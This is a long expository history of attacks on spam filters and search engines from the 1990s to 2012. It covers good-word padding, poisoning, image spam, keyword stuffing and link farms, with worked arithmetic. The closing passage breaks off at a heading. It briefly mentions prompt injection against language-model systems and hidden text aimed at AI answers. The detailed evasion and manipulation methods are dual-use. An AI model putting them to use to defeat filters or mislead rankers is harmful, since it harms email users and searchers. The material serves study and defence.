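# Attacks on spam filters, recommendation engines and other learned systems, from before deep learning to today

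## How learned filters and recommenders work, and how they can be attacked

Many of the programs that filter email, rank web pages and recommend products get their rules from data instead of from a programmer. A learned spam filter uses old email to identify words that suggest spam, and a shopping site uses past purchases to predict what a customer might buy next. An attack on such a system is a deliberate attempt to make it give wrong results, either through the inputs it receives or through the data it learns from. Spammers, sellers and website owners have attacked these systems since the 1990s, and the research field that studies such attacks is called adversarial machine learning.

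Roughly the first two decades of this history came before deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. The boundary lies somewhere between 2012 and 2014. In 2012 a deep network won ImageNet, the leading image-recognition contest, by a wide margin, and such networks soon took over the field. In 2014 a surprising finding by Szegedy and colleagues began to draw wide attention. They had shown that a change too small for a person to notice could make these networks mislabel a picture, and a picture changed this way is called an adversarial example. Many later papers date the whole subject to 2014, which Biggio and Roli (2017) call a misconception in *Wild Patterns*. They date the first real work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few changes to the text of an email could trick a spam filter. They also cite a still earlier case, in which Matsumoto and colleagues misled fingerprint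 readers with fake prints made of a plastic-like material.

### Learning from examples

Most of the early attacks were on classifiers. A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category, such as spam or ham (legitimate email). To build one, engineers collect examples, label each one, and run a training algorithm that searches a family of possible rules for the one with the smallest total error on those examples. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write this as choosing the rule f that minimises the sum of its losses on the examples. The loss on an example is zero when f gives the right answer and positive when it does not.

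Using a filter trained on old email to classify new email relies on the assumption, called stationarity, that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the training examples. If that holds, a rule that does well on a large sample of old messages should do about as well on new ones, provided it is not so flexible that it merely fits the quirks of the sample.

Data drift even without an adversary. Office mail in 2004 had different topics from office mail in 1998, and engineers dealt with this by retraining. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that learning methods built for drift let the source of the data change over time, but not in response to the classifier. The vocabulary of office mail would have shifted in the same way whichever filter a company ran, whereas spam depends on the filter. When a filter successfully blocks spam by putting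 a heavy weight on "Viagra", spammers have a reason to write "vi@gra" instead, which makes the filter's training data out of date.

Dalvi and colleagues saw the same pattern outside email, among fraudsters who drop the habits that gave them away and online merchants who keep rearranging their websites so that price-comparison programs cannot read them. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues call the broken stationarity assumption "the crux of the secure learning problem" in *The security of machine learning* (2010).

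### The naive Bayes score

*A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) introduced the naive Bayes filter, which was the most popular spam filter in the early 2000s. Its arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and that simplicity also helped spammers.

Bayes' rule gives the odds that a message is spam:

P(spam given message) / P(ham given message) = P(spam) / P(ham) × P(message given spam) / P(message given ham)

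The first ratio on the right is the general balance of spam and ham in the mailbox. Counting cannot supply the other ratio directly, because hardly any message arrives twice word for word. Here the filter's designers make the assumption that gives the method its name. They treat words as if, within spam and within ham, each occurred independently of the others. The probability of a whole message is then the product of the probabilities of its words, and those come from plain counts in the training mail. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

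score = log( P(spam) / P(ham) ) + the sum, over all words, of log( P(word given spam) / P(word given ham) )

Each term in the sum is the weight of one word, also called its log-odds. Weights are positive for words more common in spam and negative for words more common in ham. The filter blocks the message if the sum exceeds a threshold. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, describe a naive Bayes filter as just a list of weights and a threshold.

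The threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. A false positive (a ham message blocked) may lose somebody a job offer, while a false negative (a spam message let through) wastes a few seconds. Dalvi and colleagues set the value of a correct decision at 1 and that of a missed spam at −1, and tried values of −10, −100 and −1,000 for a blocked ham message. Blocking pays when its expected value is higher than that of delivering the message, which works out as

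P(spam given message) / P(ham given message) > (value of delivering ham − value of blocking ham) / (value of blocking spam − value of delivering spam)

With a value of −10 for blocked ham, the right-hand side is (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5, so the filter should block a message only when spam is more than 5.5 times as likely as ham. With a value of −1,000, the threshold is 500.5, so a spammer can get a message through even when the filter rates it as hundreds of times more likely to be spam than ham.

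This example uses invented numbers. Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the first term of the score is log 1 = 0. Suppose also that a blocked ham message has a value of −15, which makes the critical odds 16 / 2 = 8 to 1. With logarithms to base 2, the threshold is 3. For simplicity, the sum covers only words that appear in the message. A spammer sends the five words "buy cheap pills online today" and later adds three more.

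| Word | Share of spam with the word | Share of ham with the word | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 8% | 0.5% | 16 | +4 |
| cheap | 12% | 3% | 4 | +2 |
| buy | 16% | 4% | 4 | +2 |
| online | 20% | 10% | 2 | +1 |
| today | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| meeting (added) | 2% | 16% | 1/8 | −3 |
| attached (added) | 3% | 12% | 1/4 | −2 |
| agenda (added) | 1% | 4% | 1/4 | −2 |

The original message scores 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 9, which is above the threshold of 3, so the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 6, and adding "attached" lowers it to 4, which is still too high. Adding "agenda" lowers it to 2, and the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged. The filter still estimates that the message is four times as likely to be spam as ham, but this is below the eight-to-one threshold set to limit false positives.

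This is a good word attack, which adds words typical of legitimate email to a spam message so that it passes. It works because of the independence assumption. "Agenda" takes two points off the score whether it appears in committee minutes or an advertisement for pills, because the sum has no term for words that do not belong together. Lowering the threshold to 1 would catch this message, but it would also block every legitimate message that scores between 1 and 3. Maximum entropy filters, which Lowd and Meek also examined, have the same weakness. They set their weights by a different training method than naive Bayes, but they also add up the weights and compare the total with a threshold.

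Many recommendation engines use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the ratings or behaviour of people with similar tastes. If customers who enjoyed the same novels as you also enjoyed a certain film, the site suggests the film. A seller who wants to manipulate the suggestions gains little by rewording anything, but can open accounts and enter ratings, which the system then learns from.

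### Three ways to classify an attack

Padding a spam message and inventing customers are different kinds of attack. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues proposed classifying attacks along three dimensions. They used a network intrusion detector, a program that watches traffic for break-ins, as their running example. The 2010 paper restated the scheme with examples from email.

An attack's **influence** is whether it changes what the system learns or only what the system receives after training. Barreno and colleagues called attacks on the training data causative and all others exploratory. The usual terms today are poisoning, for corrupting training data, and evasion, for changing an input so that a trained system misjudges it, as when a spammer writes "vi@gra". As an example of poisoning, Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy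 it now!" and first sends harmless mail that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two use the same nine words. If the filter trains on the harmless version as legitimate mail, those words become much weaker evidence that the advertisement is spam.

An attacker can poison a system only if it learns from data that outsiders can influence, as a spam filter does when it retrains on incoming mail. The operator cannot simply turn retraining off, because the filter needs it to keep up with new spam. The attacker may not need to control much of the data. Kearns and Li, in theoretical work that goes back to 1988, considered an attacker with complete control over a fraction β of the training examples and a learner that must keep its error rate below ε. In general, the attacker can make the learner fail once β reaches ε / (1 + ε), which is about 9% of the examples for a target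 error of 10%. This is a worst-case result about learning in general, so it cannot be used to work out how much mail it takes to ruin a particular filter. Barreno and colleagues class the work as poisoning, which fits because errors in training data count as poisoning under the usual definitions, including NIST's own, although NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists it as an early instance of evasion.

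Attacks also differ in the harm they cause. An integrity attack produces false negatives, such as spam that reaches the inbox. An availability attack makes the system useless. The 2006 definition of an availability attack was one that causes too many false positives and false negatives for the system to be usable, while the 2010 definition is denial of service, usually through false positives. For example, an attacker can send spam full of ordinary business vocabulary. After training on it, the filter gives those words positive weights, which count toward spam, and starts sending real business mail to the spam folder.

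*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) gives two reasons an attacker might want a filter to block legitimate mail. A user who keeps losing real mail is likely to turn the filter off, and then sees all the spam. A dishonest business owner might also want a competitor's filter to block orders from customers.

Attacks range in **specificity** from targeted to indiscriminate, with many degrees in between. A spammer who needs one particular advertisement to get through is making a targeted attack. A spammer who tries fifty advertisements and keeps whichever one passes is making an indiscriminate attack, which is easier because only one of the fifty has to succeed.

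The three distinctions are independent, so they give eight combinations, some far more common than others. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the known attacks by real spammers were mostly evasion meant to cause false negatives, in which spammers disguised bad words or added good ones. Attacks that made a filter unusable without touching its training data were rare. The email example that Barreno and colleagues found of such an attack hardly involves learning. The attacker puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a huge spam campaign, and the victim's inbox fills with bounced messages, holiday replies and angry complaints, none of which is spam.

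Huang and colleagues later added a third kind of harm, loss of privacy, in which an attacker uses a system's answers to infer confidential facts about the data behind it. NIST also describes backdoor attacks, which combine elements of poisoning and evasion. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into an input to trigger the error. The basic division between evasion and poisoning has lasted. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), which deals with systems built on language models, still starts from it.

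### What the attacker knows and what the attack costs

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and weights. In the pills example, the attacker would read down the last column of the table and pick the most negative numbers. A black-box attacker sees only the system's outputs, and might open an account with the same email provider, send it many versions of the message, and note which ones reach the inbox. Each test message is a query. Lowd and Meek call this kind of attack active. In what they call a passive attack, the spammer gets no feedback and has to guess which words look legitimate, for instance by choosing words that are common in news articles and rare in spam.

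The wide range of cases between these extremes is usually called grey-box. A spammer who knows what kind of filter a provider runs, but not its weights, can collect similar email, train a substitute filter and read its weights instead. Biggio and Roli add that even black-box attackers know more than the name implies. Anyone attacking a spam filter knows that its designers trained it on email and that the words in a message probably matter.

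Researchers disagree about how seriously to take white-box results. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) calls them unrealistic against deployed intrusion detectors because outsiders have no access to the model's internals. NIST agrees that black-box attacks are more practical, but defends white-box analysis as a test against the worst possible opponent. The case for that test is strong, because secrets leak and a few well-chosen queries may reveal much of what a designer hoped to hide. For this reason, Barreno and colleagues followed normal security practice and assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm.

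Knowledge alone does not make an attack worthwhile. Every change to a message costs the spammer something, if only because a pitch full of odd spellings and stray words sells fewer pills. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, express the total as a weighted sum:

cost = the sum, over all features i, of aᵢ × |new value of feature i − original value of feature i|

A feature is any property the classifier measures, such as the presence of a word, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The attacker looks for the lowest-cost change that brings the score down to the threshold. In Dalvi and colleagues' version, the attacker goes ahead only if that cost is less than the gain from getting the message through. In their simplest scenario, each added word costs 1 and a delivered spam is worth 20, so the spammer can add up to about twenty words, and the pills message needed three.

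## How spammers and site owners manipulated filters and search engines, 1994 to 2012

In April 1994 two American immigration lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their services in more than six thousand discussion groups on Usenet, a message-board network older than the web. Ferrara (2019), in *The History of Digital Spam*, counts this as the first mass campaign, although in 1978 a computer company had announced a new machine to some 400 users of the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner. The lawyers did not disguise their advertisement, because there was no filter to evade. Spammers began disguising their messages later, once people had started to block junk mail.

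### Keyword rules and blocklists

The first filters used rules that people wrote by hand, such as "block any message that contains 'Viagra' or 'unsubscribe'", rather than learned ones. MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) describes two faults in these rules. Legitimate mail sometimes contains the same words (a journalist's press releases look a lot like spam), and spammers soon switched to spellings such as "V1agra", "FREEE Offer" and "un$ubscribe". Because each rule matches an exact string, changing one character is enough to evade it until somebody edits the rule.

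Spammers could also hide a word from filters without changing how it looked to the reader. Many emails use HTML, the code behind web pages, which can contain comments that never appear on the screen. Bhowmick and Hazarika (2016), in *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering*, give the example of a comment placed in the middle of the word "free". The reader sees "free", but a simple filter that searches the code finds "fr" and "ee" separated by the comment. Replacing a letter with its numerical HTML code has the same effect.

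Hand-written rules still caught a good deal of spam. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing them before he tried a learned filter. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reports that filtering on the word "click" alone would have caught 79.7% of his spam but also blocked 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam were hard to catch because each time he made the rules stricter, he lost more real messages.

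Other early defences blocked messages based on where they came from rather than what they said. In 1996 and 1997 the engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie built up the Real-time Blackhole List, a list of the network addresses of machines that had sent spam. A mail server could look up each machine that tried to connect and refuse those on the list. Spammers responded by sending through other people's machines, at first badly configured mail servers that forwarded mail for anyone, and later home computers infected with malicious software. By June 2006, according to the security company IronPort, such hijacked computers sent 80% of all spam, and blocklist operators had to keep track of a huge, changing set of ordinary people's addresses.

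A gentler method, greylisting, rejects the first delivery attempt from an unfamiliar combination of sender, recipient and server, and accepts a later one. Normal mail servers retry automatically, but spamming programs rarely did, and Ferrara reports that greylisting therefore reduced early spam. It would not stop spammers who retried.

### Filters that learned from mail

Sahami and colleagues proposed their naive Bayes filter in 1998 to replace hand-written rules, which users had to keep adjusting as junk mail changed. The filter blocked a message only if it calculated a probability above 99.9% that the message was junk.

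They trained one version on 1,538 messages and tested it on the 251 that arrived next. Using words alone, it caught 94.3% of the junk, and 97.1% of the messages it blocked were junk. Adding about 35 hand-picked phrases, such as "only $", hardly changed the results. Adding about 20 other properties of a message raised the two figures to 98.3% and 100%. These included the type of address the sender used, whether the message had an attachment, and the time of day, since most junk arrived at night. Spammers could easily have removed some of this evidence, for example by sending mail during the day.

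A trial on one person's full stream of mail gave weaker results. After training on 2,593 messages from the previous year, the filter caught 36 of the 45 junk messages (80%) that arrived the next week and blocked three of the 177 legitimate ones. One of the three was a junk message that somebody had forwarded with the words "Check out this spam...", and the other two were news stories of little interest to the recipient. Sahami and colleagues thought the filter performed well enough for commercial use.

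Few people took up the idea for four years. Graham, in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, blames the error rates. Pantel and Lin's filter, the better of the two Bayesian filters presented in 1998, caught 92% of spam but blocked 1.16% of legitimate mail. At that rate, a person who receives a hundred legitimate messages a day loses about one a day.

Graham's own filter, published in August 2002, was a variant of naive Bayes that anyone who could program could copy. It worked as follows:

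1. Collect about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and split them into tokens. A token is a run of letters, digits, dashes, apostrophes and dollar signs. The program includes the headers, which record the message's route, and ignores HTML comments.
2. Count how often each token occurs in each collection, doubling the counts for legitimate mail to reduce false positives.
3. Turn the counts into a spam probability for each token, between 0.01 and 0.99. Skip tokens that have occurred fewer than about five times.
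4. When a new message arrives, pick the fifteen tokens whose probabilities are furthest from a neutral 0.5. A token the filter has no probability for counts as 0.4.
5. Combine the fifteen, and treat the message as spam if the result is above 0.9.

The formula for the last step is

P(spam) = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / ( p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅) )

In Graham's mail, the word "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" had one of 0.99. A message with both words and no other evidence would score 0.9603 / (0.9603 + 0.0003), or 99.97%. Graham's formula is the naive Bayes sum of word weights written as a product, apart from the limit of fifteen tokens and the adjustments for false positives.

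Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones. The figures come only from his own mail, which was unusual. The name of the programming language Lisp appeared in many of his legitimate messages and in none of his spam, so it worked almost like a password. Graham considered such personal clues an advantage of the method, because he wanted every user to have a filter trained on their own mail.

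The essay quickly influenced other spam filters. Mozilla added a basic junk classifier to its email program in an early test version of release 1.3, and other filters, including SpamAssassin and SpamBayes, adopted similar methods. Graham told Haskins in an interview that he had not invented Bayesian spam filtering, only a version that worked well and was easy to build.

### Misspellings, hidden text and random words

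The tricks that had beaten keyword rules worked less well on a filter that kept learning. The table shows what Graham's rules for splitting text do to four disguised words, none of which would match a rule that searched for the plain word.

| Text in the message | What the reader sees | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| `f-r-e-e` | f-r-e-e | f-r-e-e |
| `un$ubscribe` | un$ubscribe | un$ubscribe |
| `fr<!--xx-->ee` | free | free |
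| `fr&#101;e` | free | fr, e |

Splitting a word with a comment fails at once, because the program drops the comment and joins the two halves. Odd spellings work for a while, because the program gives a new spelling a spam probability of 0.4, close enough to neutral that it will rarely be among the fifteen tokens that count. After about five appearances in reported spam, the spelling gets its own probability, which will be 0.99 if no legitimate message has ever contained it. It is then stronger evidence of spam than the original word, because an ordinary correspondent might write "free" but would hardly ever write "f-r-e-e".

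To get past a hand-written rule, a spammer needed one string that the rule's author had not thought of, and could use it until the author noticed. Against a learned filter, the same string stopped working as soon as enough users had pressed the "spam" button. Spammers therefore had to keep inventing spellings, and even if they never ran out, the filter could still use the rest of the message as evidence. In one typical spam that Graham analysed, all fifteen tokens scored 0.99, and many of them were server names and scraps of code from the headers.

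So spammers began to add harmless text as well as disguise the words that gave them away. They padded messages with random dictionary words or passages of news, often in white letters on a white background so that the recipient would not see them. Graham doubted that this would work. A word that is equally common in spam and legitimate mail has a probability near 0.5, so it is never among the fifteen tokens his filter uses to judge a message, and the words that strongly indicate legitimate mail differ from person to person. One spam message got past his filter because it happened to contain such words. It advertised a service for programmers, and twelve of its fifteen tokens pointed to legitimate mail, including "perl", "python" and "morris", the surname of a friend.

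Graham was too confident. Bhowmick and Hazarika cite 2004 experiments by Wittel and Wu in which padding spam with random words failed against the filter CRM114 but worked against SpamBayes, which is based on Graham's techniques. Padding with words typical of legitimate mail worked even better against SpamBayes. Bhowmick and Hazarika also note that a filter retrained on padded spam may block more real mail, so padding can act as an availability attack even if the spammer did not intend one.

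### Image spam

From about 2005 spammers tried putting the sales pitch in a picture instead of text. They attached the picture to a message that contained no text, or only harmless text to get past the filter. Many of these pictures promoted "penny stocks", the shares of tiny companies. The fraudsters bought the shares cheaply, sent out millions of tips, and sold when the recipients had pushed up the price. The fraud suited image spam well because the reader only had to remember the name of a stock and did not need a link to click.

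Filter makers responded with optical character recognition (OCR) software, which converts pictures of text into text that an ordinary learned filter can classify. SpamAssassin offered several add-ons for this. Spammers then added speckles, stray lines, uneven letters and coloured backgrounds to their images, much like the distorted words that websites used at the time to keep out automated visitors. These changes caused the OCR software to make mistakes but left the message readable to people.

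The other defence was to store a signature, a short code computed from a spam image, and block every later copy. Spammers responded by changing each copy slightly. Under a simple scheme, moving a few dots produced a new signature even though the advertisement looked the same, so defenders needed signatures that tolerated small changes. Bhowmick and Hazarika cite a spam database that held more than 40 million signatures by mid-2012.

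Estimates of how common image spam became vary widely. Bhowmick and Hazarika say that it made up as much as 85% of all email spam until 2010, but they cite a 2008 paper, which cannot support that date. Security companies' counts from the time put the peak at around half of all spam, in the winter of 2006 to 2007, with a steep fall by the following summer. The fall came partly because image filters improved, and partly because the pictures were large and expensive to send and spammers were already trying PDF attachments instead. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also acted against the business behind the messages by suspending trading in 35 companies in March 2007 whose shares spammers had been promoting.

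### Why spam paid, and what contained it

Graham had hoped that filters would put spammers out of business. In 2002 he estimated that at best 15 people responded to every million messages, compared with 3,000 per million for a printed catalogue. The lowest price he knew of for sending a million messages was about $200, so each response cost the spammer at least $13. A filter that stopped 95% of the messages would raise that 20-fold, to about $267, and few products sold by spam could cover that.

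The number of spam messages kept rising anyway. Bill Gates of Microsoft predicted in January 2004 that spam would soon end, but IronPort estimated that daily volume grew from 35 billion messages in June 2005 to 55 billion a year later. Much of this growth came from hijacked computers, which let spammers make up for a lower response rate by sending more messages without paying for the machines or the connection.

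The best-known measurement of that rate came in 2008, when Kanich and colleagues infiltrated the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and redirected some of its advertising to a harmless copy of an online pharmacy. Nearly 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases, or one in about 12.5 million. The average order was close to $100. At Graham's price of $200 per million, the mailing would have cost about $70,000 and brought in less than $3,000, so anyone profiting from such mail must have been paying far less. Because Graham's figure was for responses rather than orders, comparing the two does not show how much the rate had fallen.

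On November 11, 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a California hosting company whose customers controlled the machines that sent an estimated three quarters of the world's spam. Spam volume dropped by as much as half that afternoon, but it recovered within months as the spammers found new hosts.

Sender authentication and reputation had a more lasting effect. Email had no built-in check on the "From" line, so a spammer could write any address there. The Sender Policy Framework, which Meng Weng Wong first proposed in 2003, lets the owner of a domain such as example.com publish a list of the machines that may send its mail. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a digital signature, which the receiving server checks against a key the domain publishes.

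Both methods make it possible to hold a domain responsible for the mail it sends, but they don't show that a message is wanted, because a spammer can register a domain and sign everything properly. A large email provider can count how many of its users report a sender's messages as spam, and limit or refuse mail from that sender. Rewording a message doesn't improve the sender's record, so the spammer has to use a new domain, which has no good reputation yet, or break into the account of somebody who has one.

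Authentication also helps against bounced messages caused by forged "From" lines, which content filters handle badly. Bhowmick and Hazarika describe a test in which Cormack and Lynam ran six filters on 49,086 messages. The filters caught about 98% of the spam but misclassified nearly all of these bounces.

In 2019, Ferrara described spam detection at the largest providers as close to perfect. However, the companies kept their methods secret, and figures such as Cisco's claim to stop over 99.9% of spam came from their own advertising. Spam still made up an estimated half of all email in 2025, but most of it no longer reached an inbox.

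### Keyword stuffing

Site owners had a similar reason to manipulate search engines. People rarely look beyond the first few results, so a higher position brings more visitors and more sales. *Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2010) cites estimates of what a spammer could earn in 2005: a few dollars for a sale on Amazon or eBay, about $6 for a sale of Viagra, and $20 to $40 for a new member of a pornographic site. Few visitors bought anything, so a spammer needed millions of page views to make a living.

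Early search engines ranked pages mostly by their words. In *Web Spam Taxonomy*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina explain the standard measure, TF-IDF, which multiplies two numbers. Term frequency (TF) is the share of a page's words that match the search term. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is higher for terms that appear on fewer pages. In their example, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, so its TF is 0.2. It appears on 4 of the 40 pages in the collection, so its IDF is 10, and the page scores 0.2 × 10 = 2.

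The page's owner has little influence over the IDF but controls the term frequency, and can raise it by repeating a word, which is called keyword stuffing. Adding "apple" another 30 times makes it 36 of the page's 60 words and triples the score to 6. Spammers hid the extra words from visitors by making them the same colour as the background, a trick that site owners have since revived to influence the answers of AI systems. Some pasted in entire dictionaries so that a page would match rare searches with little competition. Others scattered sales terms through copied news articles, which disguised the repetition.

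Search engines responded by giving some parts of a page less weight. Abuse of the keywords tag, an invisible field where authors could list a page's topics, was so common that search engines largely or entirely ignored it. They also looked for side effects of keyword stuffing. Castillo and Davison summarise a study by Ntoulas and colleagues, which found that spam pages had unusually long titles and were so repetitive that compression software shrank them more than normal pages. In the same study, 70% of sampled pages in .biz were spam, against 20% in .com.

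### PageRank and link farms

A stronger reply was to use evidence that the page's owner did not write. Google's founders introduced PageRank in 1998. It treats a link as a recommendation, and gives more weight to recommendations from pages that are themselves well recommended. One way to understand it is to imagine a person who keeps clicking links at random. At each step the person follows a link with probability c, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page among all N pages on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of time the person spends there:

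PageRank of a page = c × (the sum, over all pages that link to it, of their PageRank ÷ their number of links) + (1 − c)/N

A page that nobody links to gets only the last term, 0.15/N. Spammers exploited that small amount because every new page receives it, however worthless the page is. A link farm is a group of pages built to collect these amounts and pass them to one target.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the best design. The spammer makes k pages that link only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. Let t be the PageRank of the target and b that of each supporting page. The target divides its score among k links, so

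b = ct/k + (1 − c)/N

The target receives the full contribution of all k pages:

t = ckb + (1 − c)/N

Putting the first equation into the second gives t = c²t + (1 − c)(1 + ck)/N. Since 1 − c² = (1 − c)(1 + c), this simplifies to

t = (1 + ck) / ((1 + c)N)

With c = 0.85 and k = 100, the target scores 86/(1.85N), or about 46.5/N, which is about 310 times the score of a page without any links to it. If the target linked to no pages instead of linking back to the farm, it would score only 12.9/N. The farm's 101 pages together hold 101/N, exactly the average share for that many pages, so the farm adds no PageRank overall. It moves nearly half of that total to the one page that the spammer wants people to find.

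Two spammers could both raise their scores by cooperating. If each has a farm of 100 pages, and the two target pages link only to each other instead of back to their farms, each target's score rises from 46.5/N to 86/N.

Links from outside the farm helped even more. Suppose a respected page has a PageRank of 1,000/N and ten links, one of which points to the spammer's target. That link passes on 100/N before damping, and the loop between the target and the farm amplifies this, so the target gains 306/N. The spammer would need about 670 more farm pages for the same gain. This explains why spammers filled the comment sections of blogs with links and bought expired domains that other sites still linked to. They also set up "honey pots", pages with useful content, such as copied software manuals, to attract genuine links.

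Link farms worked on a large scale. Castillo and Davison report a study by Eiron and colleagues, who computed PageRank for 100 million pages and found that 11 of the top 20 had reached that rank through link manipulation.

Unlike a trained spam filter, TF-IDF and PageRank are formulas that engineers chose without training on labelled examples of good and bad pages. Spammers manipulated the words and links that went into these formulas, and search companies could not respond by retraining them. They had to change the formulas or supplement them with other methods.

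### Google bombs and TrustRank

Activists used links too. A search engine treats the clickable words of a link as a description of the page it leads to, so a page can rank for a phrase that does not appear on it. During the US presidential election of 2004, a search for "miserable failure" returned George W. Bush's White House page first, because bloggers around the world had linked to it with those words. People called this a Google bomb. Bar-Ilan (2007), in *Manipulating search engine algorithms*, took such cases as proof that the public could manipulate search results. Google changed its algorithm in January 2007 to stop most Google bombs from working, and searches for "miserable failure" then mainly returned pages about the prank.

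TrustRank was a more general answer to link spam. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, based it on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. They kept the PageRank formula except for its last term, which gives every page an equal amount. TrustRank divided this term among a small set of sites that a person had checked, and trust then flowed from these sites along their links.

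A link farm's pages no longer receive any score merely for existing, so the term containing k disappears from the arithmetic above. If trusted sites pass a total of λ to the target, its score is cλ/(1 − c²) however many supporting pages the farm has, and it is zero if λ is zero.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. They inspected 1,250 candidates by hand and accepted only 178 as trusted seeds, all run by an identifiable organisation such as a university or company. They then judged a separate sample, in which 135 of the 748 usable sites were spam. Spam made up almost 20% of the usable sample sites that PageRank placed roughly between 87th and 750th. TrustRank's highest levels, which covered a larger group of sites, contained virtually no spam.

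One of the researchers did all the judging, after watching professionals at work, so the exact percentages depend on one person's idea of spam. The method also could not assess the more than 13 million sites with no incoming links, although these would rank low in any case. Its main weakness was that a link from a respectable site still passed on trust when a spammer had slipped it into a comment or paid for it.

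In January 2005, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft responded to comment spam by agreeing on "nofollow", a label for links that should earn no ranking credit. Blog software began to add it automatically to links in comments. Paid links were harder to deal with because they look like any other link.

### J.C. Penney, Panda and Penguin

In February 2011 *The New York Times* reported that for months, including the Christmas season, the American department store J.C. Penney had ranked at or near the top of Google for searches as general as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". A search specialist working for the newspaper found 2,015 pages where phrases such as "casual dresses" linked to the store's site. Many were on sites unrelated to clothes. The company denied knowing about the links and fired its search consultants.

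Google's ranking system had not caught this, so its staff demoted the store by hand. J.C. Penney fell from first place to 71st in the results for "Samsonite carry on luggage" in about two hours. Google had used manual penalties before. In 2006 it temporarily removed BMW's German site from its index for deceptive redirects, which send human visitors to a different page from the one the search engine has read. Such penalties work because they do not rely on software to recognise a trick, but people can review only a tiny part of the web.

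Two automatic changes followed. Panda, released later in February 2011, lowered the ranking of sites with thin or copied content and noticeably affected almost 12% of searches in the United States. Two Google engineers, Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts, told *Wired* that they had asked human raters questions such as whether they would trust a site with their credit card details, and had then developed a classifier that reproduced the raters' preferences. Site owners now faced a learned model of quality instead of a formula they could work out on paper.

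Penguin followed in April 2012 and affected about 3% of English-language searches. It demoted sites for keyword stuffing and manipulative links, including paid ones, so the links spammers had collected to raise their rankings could now lower them. Unscrupulous site owners could also point bad links at a competitor to get it demoted. In October 2012 Google released a tool that let site owners list the incoming links they wanted Google to ignore.

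## Experiments on evading spam filters, 2004 to 2005

Paul Graham doubted that padding would beat learned filters, because the words that would help a spammer differ from person to person. In *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (2002), he argued that spammers had no way of finding out such words, which include the names of a person's friends and the terms that person uses at work.

Graham's own results supported this for the first year. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that his filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam, although spammers had started padding their messages. Some tricks backfired, such as putting randomly generated names in the "From" line. Nobody named Krystal or Louella had ever sent Graham legitimate email, so the filter counted those names as evidence of spam. He thought the only strategy likely to work was to rewrite the whole pitch in less suspicious language. Spammers'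 software could not do this, he wrote, because "It would take AI to do that."

These observations all came from spam that one person happened to receive. In 2004 and 2005, several researchers deliberately attacked filters and counted how many messages got through.

### Random words and web bugs

At a conference at MIT in 2004, John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on POPFile, a naive Bayes filter he wrote. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) gives the results. The first attack added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

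The second attack used feedback. Each test message contained random words and a web bug, a remote image that the recipient's email program downloads when it displays the message. The download shows the sender that the message got past the filter. Graham-Cumming trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in the messages that had got through. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam message into that user's inbox.

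The words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", which puzzled people who read about the experiment. Peters (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott there. If so, Graham was right that the best words are personal, but a patient spammer could still discover them.

Few spammers would have had the patience to send ten thousand test messages to one inbox when they mail millions of people. The feedback from those messages is also easy to cut off. Atwood, in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, noted that Microsoft's Service Pack 2 for Windows XP made Outlook Express block images from senders outside the user's address book, which disables web bugs.

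Spammers could learn a person's vocabulary more easily from web pages. They already ran programs that collected email addresses there, and these programs could also save the unusual words near each address. In *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) tried this on himself, and his filter rated about 40% of the uncommon words near his address as "pure ham". He found the method less effective than web bugs, but it needs no test messages.

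Peters had occasionally seen real spammers do something similar. They replied to a message the victim had posted on a public mailing list, kept the subject line and full text, and attached an advertisement. The victim's own words got the reply past the filter. However, the spammer had to prepare a different message for each person, and a reader who finds an advertisement in an apparent reply is more likely to be angry than to buy anything.

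### A disputed test of SpamBayes

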